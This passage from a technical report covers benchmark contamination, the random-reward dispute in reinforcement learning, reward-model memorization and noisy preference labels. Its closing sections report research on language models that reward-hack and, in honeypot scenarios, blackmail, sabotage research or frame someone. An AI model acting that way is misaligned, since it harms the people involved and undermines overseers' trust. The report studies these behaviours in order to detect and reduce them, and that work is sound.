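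Applying the same calculation to all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84, which would keep it in first place. This estimate errs on the high side, because ERNIE may also have memorized items that it did not recite. The true figure is probably between 68.55 and 84. That range is too wide to rank the four models, and only new questions could narrow it.

### A model that improved on random rewards

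In 2025, contamination became the centre of a dispute about training that seemed to work with no information in it at all.

The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as the newest type of training after pretraining. It replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The language model writes a group of answers to a problem, say 16, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, then computes an advantage for each answer:

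advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checking program with a coin flip, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. With random rewards, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so the model should learn nothing about mathematics from them. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding the model only for matching a wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

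The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards left the scores of Llama and OLMo models flat or lowered them. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after all the models' training data were collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The test has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

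### Contamination, clipping and model strength

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could recite the rest for more than half of them, so it had probably seen the answers too. Training on random rewards may have made it more likely to produce those answers. This fits the lack of improvement in Llama, which could recite almost none of the problems.

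Shao and colleagues propose that random rewards strengthen habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way of running the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Without any training, making it begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

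They suggest that the push towards existing habits comes from clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Clipping discourages changes of more than about 20% in each token's probability during one round of updates. When random updates carry a token outside this band, clipping on average pulls it back. In Wu and colleagues' example, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it at either end, so the pulls cancel out. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. It can leave the band only at the bottom, so clipping only pulls it up. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

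This mechanism would work equally well on a habit of writing code and on a memorized answer. Wu and colleagues use it to explain how random rewards bring out memorized answers, so the two explanations partly overlap.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributed at least 17 times less to the updates than the ordinary training signal did. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had reported improvement only in the run with clipping, though they also found that runs without it could improve or get worse by chance. Runs vary too much for a handful from each team to settle the question. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still gives clipping as the explanation.

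Chen and colleagues' own explanation is model strength. A strong model gets most of its answers right, so a coin flip seldom rewards a wrong one. They measure the damage by how much of the advantage that correct answers should have received is lost. If c of the G answers in a group are right, the expected loss is

c(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 3 when either 12 or 4 are right. It therefore shrinks as a strong model improves, but a weak model can lose just as little. The expected loss also equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given to the right answers, so on average no advantage is left to learn from, however strong the model is. The formula can help explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why those curves should go up. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, unrewarded right answers account for more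 of the damage than rewarded wrong ones, which they think makes improvement more likely.

Their experiments are better evidence than the formula. A stronger version of Llama, trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen did, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. A smaller Qwen model gained less. When trained on harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores fluctuated without really improving, while two stronger models did improve. However, they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and the reasoning model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result can't rule out contamination.

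Some of the apparent gain from random rewards may come from underestimating the model's starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's starting score was too low because the usual test wraps each question in a chat format that the base model had never learned. Without that format, the untrained model did about as well as the one trained on random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by Shao's team, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and others, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attribute the reported gains to the evaluation and the details of the algorithm.

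### Tests on problems no model had seen

If contamination explains the gains, they should disappear on new problems. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, such as a chain of ten additions, divisions and squares, so they could not have been in any model's training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable, and any gains were small and mostly vanished when the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

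Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains and that mathematical strength does not. Their result supports the first claim more than the second. Unlike the MATH-500 problems, the new ones are long calculations with awkward decimals, on which Qwen's habits may help less, and the model was less sure of its answers to them from the start. If mathematical strength explained the gains, we would also expect random rewards to fail on problems that the model finds hard.

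Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. They tracked its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when predictions are better. As Qwen trained on wrong rewards, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the questions and answers together. It was getting better at producing those answers and worse at predicting the text around them. Llama got worse at both. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

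They then copied the trained model's internal activations into the original model, layer by layer, to see where the improvement came from. Copying activations restored much of the trained model's accuracy up to layer 20, but had much less effect in later layers. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of stored answers, and report that they could strengthen or weaken the effect by rescaling particular neurons there. This reasoning is partly circular because they counted every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which would include any question that Qwen now solved because it had switched to code. The perplexity results are harder to explain without memorization. However, the model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and abilities it already had.

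In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain test scores. They took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

| Copy of OLMo-2-7B | Starting accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
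| Early in pretraining | Very low | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly afterwards, after 5 billion tokens of more selective data | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

The model in the last row can't have memorized the test problems, because they were new. But it may have seen many problems of the same type, since the later data were chosen partly to teach such tasks. Random rewards could therefore have brought out either a general skill or just a familiar format.

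Mao and colleagues tested the strength explanation by training two of these copies on the same answers, with the same rewards assigned by coin flip. The later copy gained 13.7 points on average from one set of answers, compared with 2.9 for the earlier copy. Both copies were rewarded for the same wrong answers, so the difference must come from the models themselves. In another experiment, they replaced each maths question with random tokens. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% when the instruction to solve a maths problem was left in place, but no run rose above 23% without it.

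These gains are unreliable, however. The average gain of 26.8 points came from eight runs, four of which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 copies from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Reporting the best of 32 runs has the same problem as reporting the best of 20 scorers.

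The researchers agree that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any real improvement must come from something the model had already learned. They disagree about what that is. For Qwen on MATH-500, memorized answers very likely explain a large part of the gain, and an unfair starting score explains another part. OLMo's gains on new problems show that random rewards can also work without memorized test items. It remains unclear why random rewards work for some copies of a model but not for others trained only slightly longer, and whether clipping matters.

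### Running a random-reward control

Anyone who claims that a model learned something from a reward should run the same training with random rewards. This control is similar to the shuffled-label test, but it can reveal contamination, which the shuffled-label test misses. The model trains on random rewards, but the team scores it against the true answers. If the model had already memorized those answers, its score can rise in the control too.

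1. Train the model with the real rewards and again with random ones, keeping the problems, prompts, settings and number of steps the same. Repeat both several times and report every run, because single runs can differ by 50 points or more.
2. Do this with models from at least two families. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need almost no correct answers, and found that both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did nothing for other families.
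3. Test on questions written after the model's training data were collected.
4. Compare the results with the untrained model's score under the best prompt you can find, not just the default one.

On MATH-500, Qwen gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 points in the control, so at most 7.7 points of the gain are clear evidence that correctness mattered. The third step is necessary even if the control shows no gain, because correct rewards might themselves teach a model to recite answers it has seen.

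A control can also strengthen a claim. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the problems. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. When they reversed half of the rewards, which leaves no information about correctness, the model learned nothing. The improvement in that set-up therefore came from the remaining correct rewards.

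The survey gives a simple formula for how much information is left. If a checker rewards wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, and its mistakes are otherwise random, it scales the training signal by

J = 1 − a − b

Coin flips have a = b = 0.5, so J = 0. Reversing 40% of the rewards gives J = 0.2. A checker as unreliable as the honesty judges, who were wrong a quarter of the time, would have J = 0.5 if its mistakes were random, so learning would be slower but still possible.

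The formula does not apply to mistakes that the model can learn to exploit. In one experiment in the survey, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. An honesty scorer that rewards confident falsehoods makes this kind of mistake.

When the company uses its scorer to train the language model, it can run the control by shuffling the scores among the answers to each prompt. If the language model becomes just as honest with shuffled scores, the improvement did not come from the scorer. The test prompts should be new as well. Questions about recent events would mostly measure what was in the model's training data, so the company could instead supply a newly written document with each prompt and check whether the answer reports it truthfully.

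## Checking reward models trained on human preferences

Training with shuffled scores shows whether the honesty scorer's judgements made the language model more honest, but not what the scorer learned from the judges. The company has to test that separately, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing how the training loss treats a pair of answers and what counts as a wrong label when people disagree about values.

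### How a reward model learns from pairs

Teams usually build a reward model from a trained language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

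The loss on a pair is −ln σ(m), where the margin m is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser. A margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.693, which is the chance value, a margin of 2 gives 0.127, and a margin of −2 gives 2.127. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

Multiplying every score by the same number does change the loss. Suppose the honesty scorer ranks 98% of its training pairs as labelled and the other 2% the wrong way round, all with a margin of 1. Its loss is 0.333. If all its scores become 3.9 times as large, the loss drops to 0.098, although the rankings stay the same. If it ranked every pair as labelled, its loss would keep falling towards zero for as long as the scores grew. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for related losses that use graded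 labels such as "slightly better". A falling loss late in training may therefore mean only that the model has become more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

This confidence extends to its mistakes. Afsharrad and colleagues trained one reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and another with their own loss, which uses the graded labels. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, the plain version made 433 errors. In those errors, it scored the wrong answer above the correct one by an average of 3.8, which means it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 2%. The other model made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5. Some of the difference in margin may come from scale, because their method includes a penalty that indirectly keeps scores small.

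### Slips, ambiguous pairs and minority views

When one honesty label contradicts what most judges would say, the data set doesn't show why. The judge may have clicked the wrong button. Both answers may have been half true, so the judge could have gone either way. Or the judge may sincerely believe, unlike most of the others, that leaving out a small risk is dishonest.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model slips and ambiguity separately. A slip reverses any label with the same probability. Ambiguity depends on the pair, and the better answer wins with probability

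σ( (true score of the better answer − true score of the worse one) / ω )

where a larger ω means less certain judges. With ω = 1, judges mislabel about 5% of pairs whose true scores differ by 3, but 45% of pairs whose true scores differ by 0.2.

Both models assume that every pair has one true ranking, which leaves no room for a minority view. If 60% of judges sincerely prefer A and 40% prefer B, a reward model without information about who is judging minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 0.6, with a margin of 0.41. When the company then trains its language model on the scores, A always scores higher than B, so the language model can end up always answering the way the majority prefers.

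Estimates of label noise often don't separate these cases. Pan and colleagues, for example, list both fatigue and subjective interpretation as causes of noise. The software they used flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, whereas Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30% for the same data.

The company can tell the cases apart by sending a sample of pairs back to the same judges some weeks later and also showing the sample to new judges.

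| | The same judge on a second look | Other judges | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes the label | Mostly agree with the new label | Correct it |
| Ambiguous pair | Changes it about half the time | Are split, and change their minds too | Record a tie or drop the pair |
| Minority view | Keeps the label and can explain it | Mostly disagree, and keep theirs | Keep it, note who gave it, and decide whose standard the model should follow |

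Cohere's *Command A* report describes a way to record ties. The company trained its reward model with a target probability of 0.999 for the preferred answer in its most trusted pairs and 0.5 for either answer in trusted ties, so the loss on a tie is lowest when both answers get equal scores.

The earlier calculations with an error rate e apply to slips and ambiguity, but not to disagreements over values. A judge can be wrong about whether an answer gives the right date, but whether omitting a small risk makes an answer dishonest depends partly on the judge's values. Until the company chooses a standard, no measurement can show that the scorer gets such pairs right. A noise floor estimated from disagreement between judges includes all three cases and can't separate them.

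Random labeling mistakes do limited harm if there is enough data. In Im and Li's analysis of data where preferred and rejected answers are hard to tell apart, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. Compared with error-free labels, this requires at least four times as many pairs at a 25% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%. These figures are only a rough guide for reward models, because the analysis covers methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs for a short time. It also assumes that mistakes are independent. If the judges all trust long answers, more of their labels would only make the reward model favor long answers more reliably.

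### What 25 retrainings showed

Verhoeven and colleagues ran the most direct study of what reward models memorize, the 25-run experiment this report used earlier to define memorization. Their data came from two sets of conversations in which people chose between chatbot answers.

| | PRISM | COMMUNITY (English part) |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,400, from 38 countries | About 770, from India and the United States |
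| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Who wrote the answers | Up to 21 language models in the first turn, then the winning model | One language model |
| What people recorded | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer | The best of four answers |

They split the data by user, so each person's pairs were either all in a training set or all out of it. Their memorization score, called counterfactual memorization, is calculated for each pair as the average probability of the preferred answer in the 20 runs that trained on the pair, minus the average in the five that did not. Three invented pairs show why they also looked at the two averages separately.

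| The user preferred | Average when trained on | Average when held out | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, complete answer | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| A one-word answer | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| One of two political opinions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The models learned the long answer from other people's pairs, memorized the one-word answer, and never learned the political preference. The score is the same in the first and last rows.

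To find out which pairs the models memorized, the researchers described each answer with 84 features, such as its length and whether it refused the request. They trained a small network to predict average counterfactual memorization from these features and from what the data sets recorded about users and answers. The features explained 39% of the variation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY.

The researchers expected a good reward model to learn general rules and memorize the difficult exceptions, as in Feldman's account of rare cases. Instead, the models memorized easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one answer. After training on a pair, the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability when the preference was stronger. On held-out PRISM pairs, the strength of the preference made little difference except at the extremes. They suggest that the models were lowering their loss by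 widening margins where it was safe to do so.

One caveat to that result is that the training loss on PRISM used the strength of each preference, which gave the models a direct signal about which pairs were easy. However, the pattern also appeared on COMMUNITY, where the loss had no such term. Another caveat is that the measure uses probabilities, so it counts extra confidence as memorization. A pair that goes from 0.80 when held out to 0.98 after training scores 0.18, although the models may have ranked it correctly every time.

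The reward models also memorized incidental features of how researchers had built the data. On PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never received this information, but they could infer it from style, and they learned to favour the language models that people usually favoured. When a person chose an answer from a less popular model, the reward models did badly on that pair unless they had trained on it.

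On COMMUNITY, where one model wrote every answer, the reward models had to memorize the choices of people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the researchers attribute the memorization to the recruitment. The data can't separate the effect of recruitment from that of education, because almost everyone who joined in that round had at most a secondary education. Less educated people may instead want different answers, in which case the memorized choices reflect a minority view rather than an artifact of recruitment.

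Finally, the models applied simple rules too widely. They gave higher scores to answers that were long, complex or compliant with the request, and they relied on these features more for held-out pairs than for training pairs. They had to memorize the cases where someone preferred a short answer or a refusal. A separate analysis of the answers' internal representations supports this for PRISM, where the most memorized pairs tended to have brief preferred answers, sometimes a single word. The same analysis found a much weaker pattern on COMMUNITY.

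This result matters most for the honesty scorer, because the language model trained with it will produce only new answers. A scorer can get every short, honest answer in its training data right by memorizing it and still rank new pairs by length.

Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Averages over five held-out runs are noisy. If the probability for a pair typically varies by 0.2 between runs, the standard error is about 0.09, which is larger than many of the differences they want to measure. Splitting by user could confuse differences between pairs with differences between people, though scores varied far more within each person's pairs than between people. The links between features and memorization are associations, and proving a cause would require editing the models' internal representations. The main models had only 1 billion parameters, and only small adapters were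 trained. A smaller experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave strongly correlated results and slightly more memorization, but they draw no conclusion about models above 10 billion. They also trained for three epochs to bring out memorization, although one epoch would have given the best accuracy.

### Training on random preferences

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how much noise a reward model can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with their own loss function on HelpSteer2, a set of roughly 8,700 pairs that people labelled on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". Before training, they replaced some labels with random points on the scale. Three of the seven points favour each answer and one is neutral, so a random label still favours the right answer three times in seven. The second column of the table gives the resulting share of reversed labels,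 assuming the original labels were right.

| Labels replaced at random | Labels that now favour the wrong answer | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 |
| All | 43% | 0.532 |

When every label is random, as many labels favour the right answer as the wrong one, and the score is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When three-quarters are random, labels for the right answer still outnumber the reversed ones by 57% to 32%. The random mistakes partly cancel out, and the model learns from the remaining majority of correct labels. The honesty data, with 25% of labels wrong, would fall between the third and fourth rows if the judges' mistakes were random.

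With Afsharrad and colleagues' own loss, the model scored 0.757 when half the labels were random and 0.722 when three-quarters were. They also trained the same language model on the original labels with two other published losses, and got the same two scores. A team that saw only a score of 0.757 therefore couldn't infer that half the labels were random. A benchmark score depends on the starting model, the loss, the settings and the labels together, so a good score is weak evidence that the labels were good.

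It is even weaker evidence against systematic errors. In another run, the researchers moved every label one step up or down the scale, and the score was 0.846. Nearly all the labels were wrong, but few of them favoured the other answer, so the benchmark score did not fall. If the judges had instead shared a preference that RewardBench also rewards, the score could have gone up.

The overall score of 0.532 also combines very different results across categories. The model trained on purely random labels was right on 66.8% of reasoning questions and 48.0% of safety questions. A model with nothing to learn still ranks answers, and if it happens to score longer answers higher, for example, it will do well wherever the correct answers are longer. Comparing a reward model with random-label training on a fixed benchmark should therefore involve several random-label runs.

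The same experiment shows that reward models do not always memorize their training labels. When all the labels were random, the model's fit to its training data barely improved over five epochs with these training settings, even though the model had far more capacity than it needed to store the labels.

### Does a second epoch cause memorization?

Cohere's reward models, by contrast, collapsed on a second epoch. The company responded by training in two stages, according to the *Command A* report. It first made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by a group of existing reward models, and then trained on about 350,000 high-quality pairs with a much lower learning rate.

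The report gives no figures for the collapse, and other teams have trained for longer without one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 of the team's best reward models, one for each combination of starting model and training data. Eight of these had trained for two epochs. Because the team chose the best version of each by its benchmark score, the list shows that two epochs can work, but not that they usually help. Verhoeven's models lie in between, losing two or three percentage points of accuracy by the third epoch. Measuring held-out accuracy at the end of every epoch, and several times within the first, is more sensible than adopting a fixed rule for the number of epochs.

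### The Skywork case

In autumn 2024, two reward models from the company Skywork ranked first and seventh on RewardBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had trained them on about 80,000 carefully selected public preference pairs, as described in *Skywork-Reward*. While Liu, Zeng and colleagues were writing that report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

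Nathan Lambert of the RewardBench team posted the details in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script looked for runs of 7 to 13 words that appeared in both a RewardBench prompt and a training prompt. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them about mathematics or programming. Some of the matching prompts were plainly the same text, such as a request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Others may share only a stock phrase, since seven words are enough for a match.

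Most of the matching prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a data set made by giving the language model Llama 3.1 an empty chat template and letting it generate the user's question. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model was reproducing them. If so, contamination passed from one model's pretraining data into another model's preference data without any person copying a test question.

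Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and trained again.

| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts that match RewardBench | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match | 673 | 460 |
| Score of the 8-billion-parameter model | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Score of the 27-billion-parameter model | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both scores rose, although removing contamination should lower them. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences unlike those RewardBench tests, but they did not examine the pairs closely enough to confirm this.

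A simpler explanation for why the scores didn't fall is that the script measured overlap in prompts, not answers. A reward model has to choose between two particular answers, and seeing the same prompt with other answers doesn't reveal which one the benchmark counts as correct. The gains of about half a point may also be ordinary variation between training runs, since the report gives only one result for each version.

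Later results make a real improvement less likely. Malik and colleagues found that the cleaned models scored slightly lower than the originals on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new. The original 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 and the cleaned one 75.3, while the smaller original scored 73.1 and its cleaned version 71.7. The case shows that the size and even the direction of contamination's effect are hard to predict from a count of matching prompts, not that contamination is harmless.

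The same script found 15,349 matching prompts in another popular collection of about 700,000 preference pairs, so the problem was not confined to one company. Liu and colleagues also raised their larger model's score to 96.8 through further data selection, but did not release that version. They wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected better judgement or overfitting to the benchmark.

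Outsiders could investigate because Skywork had published its data, but it did not publish the data for its next series, Skywork-Reward-V2. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, therefore tested whether those models relied on a quirk of one benchmark, in which 154 questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Deleting this instruction, and the repeated letters from the answers, should not change which answer is right. Four Skywork models dropped by 4.6 to 5.9 points, but the best one dropped by 13.6, from 80.5 to 66.9. The extra drop amounts to about 12 questions. Wang treats it as a sign of overfitting to the format, not as proof that the test was in the training data.

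### New prompts and lower scores

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mainly from previously unpublished questions that real users had asked chatbots. They checked the prompts against 20 common language-model tests and found no overlap. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

The test also changed in other ways, so this drop doesn't measure how much contamination had inflated the old scores. The questions are harder, and in most categories the reward model must now pick one correct answer out of four instead of two, so guessing gives 25%. If a model ranks the correct answer above any one wrong answer 93.8% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will rank it above all three wrong answers 0.938³ = 82.5% of the time. For Skywork's larger model, which went from 93.8 to 75.8, the new format could therefore explain up to 11 of the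 18 points. Real mistakes on the same prompt tend to occur together, which would make the effect smaller. The drop still shows that the old scores overstated how well these models judge difficult new questions.

The company could use RewardBench 2's 475 questions on factual accuracy as an outside test of its honesty scorer. Skywork's larger model got 73.7% of them right. The questions tend to leave out hard cases, because two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate. Some of the wrong answers also came from a model told to insert subtle errors, so a scorer could learn to catch planted errors and still miss an answer that misleads by omission.

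A high score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well for training a language model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question, and those with higher RewardBench 2 scores generally picked better answers (a correlation of 0.87). But when they used 17 of the reward models to train a language model, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the top scorers did poorly because they were built from a different language model than the one being trained.

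### The order of checks for the honesty scorer

The company should start with the split between training and test data, because every later result depends on it. The test pairs need new prompts, new judges and answers from a language model absent from the training data. Holding out a fifth of the prompts and a fifth of the judges leaves 400 of the existing 10,000 pairs for testing. If five language models wrote the answers in equal numbers, also holding out one of them would cut that to 160. Collecting 400 new pairs would be better. Some of them should have both answers written by the same language model, so that the reward model can't pick the preferred answer by recognising its author's style.

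If the scorer agrees with 70% of the judges' labels in an ordinary random split but only 63% on the fresh pairs, then either the fresh pairs are harder or part of its earlier success depended on familiar prompts, judges or models.

Next, the company has people check the 400 fresh pairs against sources, as it would for any held-out set with noisy labels. They settle 340 pairs and set aside the other 60 as ties or disagreements about values. The scorer is right on 255 of the settled pairs, or 75%. This is higher than 63% because the judges' random mistakes no longer count against the scorer.

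The company then compares the scorer with a rule that always picks the longer answer. This comparison takes minutes once the clean labels exist. The rule is right on 245 of the 340 pairs, or 72%.

| | The honest answer is longer (245 pairs) | The honest answer is shorter (95 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 245 right | 0 right |
| Honesty scorer | 225 right | 30 right |

The scorer and the rule disagree on 50 pairs, and the scorer is right on 30 of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so there is little evidence that the scorer, an 8-billion-parameter model, judges honesty better than a word count does. The right-hand column serves as a conflict test, which the scorer fails badly.

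Retraining on shuffled labels comes last because it takes the most computing time. Suppose two shuffled runs match 96% of their shuffled training labels in the usual number of epochs and score close to 50% on held-out pairs. The held-out score gives no sign of a leak in the pipeline. But the original training accuracy of 98% is then no evidence of learning, because the model can score almost as high by memorizing random labels.

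Given these results, the company should not train its language model on the scorer. Correcting errors in the old labels would help a little, but the scorer will probably keep giving long answers higher scores until the company trains it on many correctly labelled pairs in which the honest answer is shorter.

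## Checking values trained into a language model

If the company has no scorer it can trust, it could train honesty into its language model more directly. Developers commonly train values into a model in three ways. They can fine-tune it on example conversations in which the assistant behaves as they want. They can train it on documents that describe the desired conduct, such as a set of principles or stories about an AI that follows them. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a reward model or a checking program) scores the model's own answers.

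When a model is trained on conversations and documents, the loss can fall a long way before the model learns any values, because the loss is averaged over all tokens and most of them only carry wording. Suppose a training reply has 200 tokens, and one of them decides whether the assistant admits that it doesn't know the answer. At first the loss is 0.693 on the deciding token, equivalent to a 50% guess, and 2.0 on each of the others, for an average of 1.993. If the model learns only the style of the replies, and the loss on the other tokens drops to 1.0, the average falls to 0.998. The average would fall only to 1.990 if the model instead learned just when to admit ignorance and gave the deciding token a probability of 0.99.

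Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since the reward can rise because the model has learned the tone and layout that its grader likes.

### Reciting, applying and acting

A model can know a principle without following it, so the company needs to decide which of three things it is testing.

| What the test measures | Example for honesty | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting a principle | Asking the model what it should do when it doesn't know an answer | Whether it does so |
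| Applying it in a familiar setting | New questions in the same format as the training conversations | Whether the habit depends on the format |
| Acting on it in an unfamiliar setting | Giving the model a programming job in which it could hide a failed test | Settings that nobody tried |

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained experimental versions of its language model, Claude, on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Versions that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and were less likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. The researchers conclude that the models had partly internalized the text. However, the versions had trained on different amounts of material, and more training could have improved recall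 and conduct separately.

Other results in the same work show that how well a model recites its values can differ from how it behaves. Reinforcement learning improved factual recall of the constitution without improving the open-ended scores. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. In a test that tempted the model to sabotage research, it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A company can run this name comparison in minutes, and a large difference suggests that the model's good conduct depends on the name.

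### From chat to agents

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar settings concerns agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a code editor. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* studied reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by cheating instead of doing the task. A model that learned to cheat in real training environments also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to those tasks. After safety training on chat-style conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a team that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

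Kutasov and colleagues blame a similar gap for the blackmail they saw in Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to some of the training conversations. The model's behavior as an agent then improved faster, even though it never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same.

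Safety training sometimes carries over. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of agents, cites work by Plaut in which agents' safety training survived later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed from the one in chat.

### Training on the test or on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of fixing the problem. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypots, scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

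| Added training | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant doesn't take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

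The model that misbehaved in about 15% of scenarios was trained on examples that all showed the right behaviour in situations much like the test. It could have fitted those examples well and still misbehaved that often.

The models in the last two rows have the same score but behave differently in other situations. In a broader automated audit, the version trained on advice did best, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

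It's less clear that the reasons made the difference. To produce the advice conversations, a model drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the constitution. After training on the drafts without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, worse than after training on plain test-like examples. So changing the subject from the AI's dilemmas to the user's was not enough, and the result may depend as much on the general quality of the replies as on their reasoning. Also, a single company ran the experiments, testing its own methods mainly on two sizes of its own models.

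### Two values from the same examples

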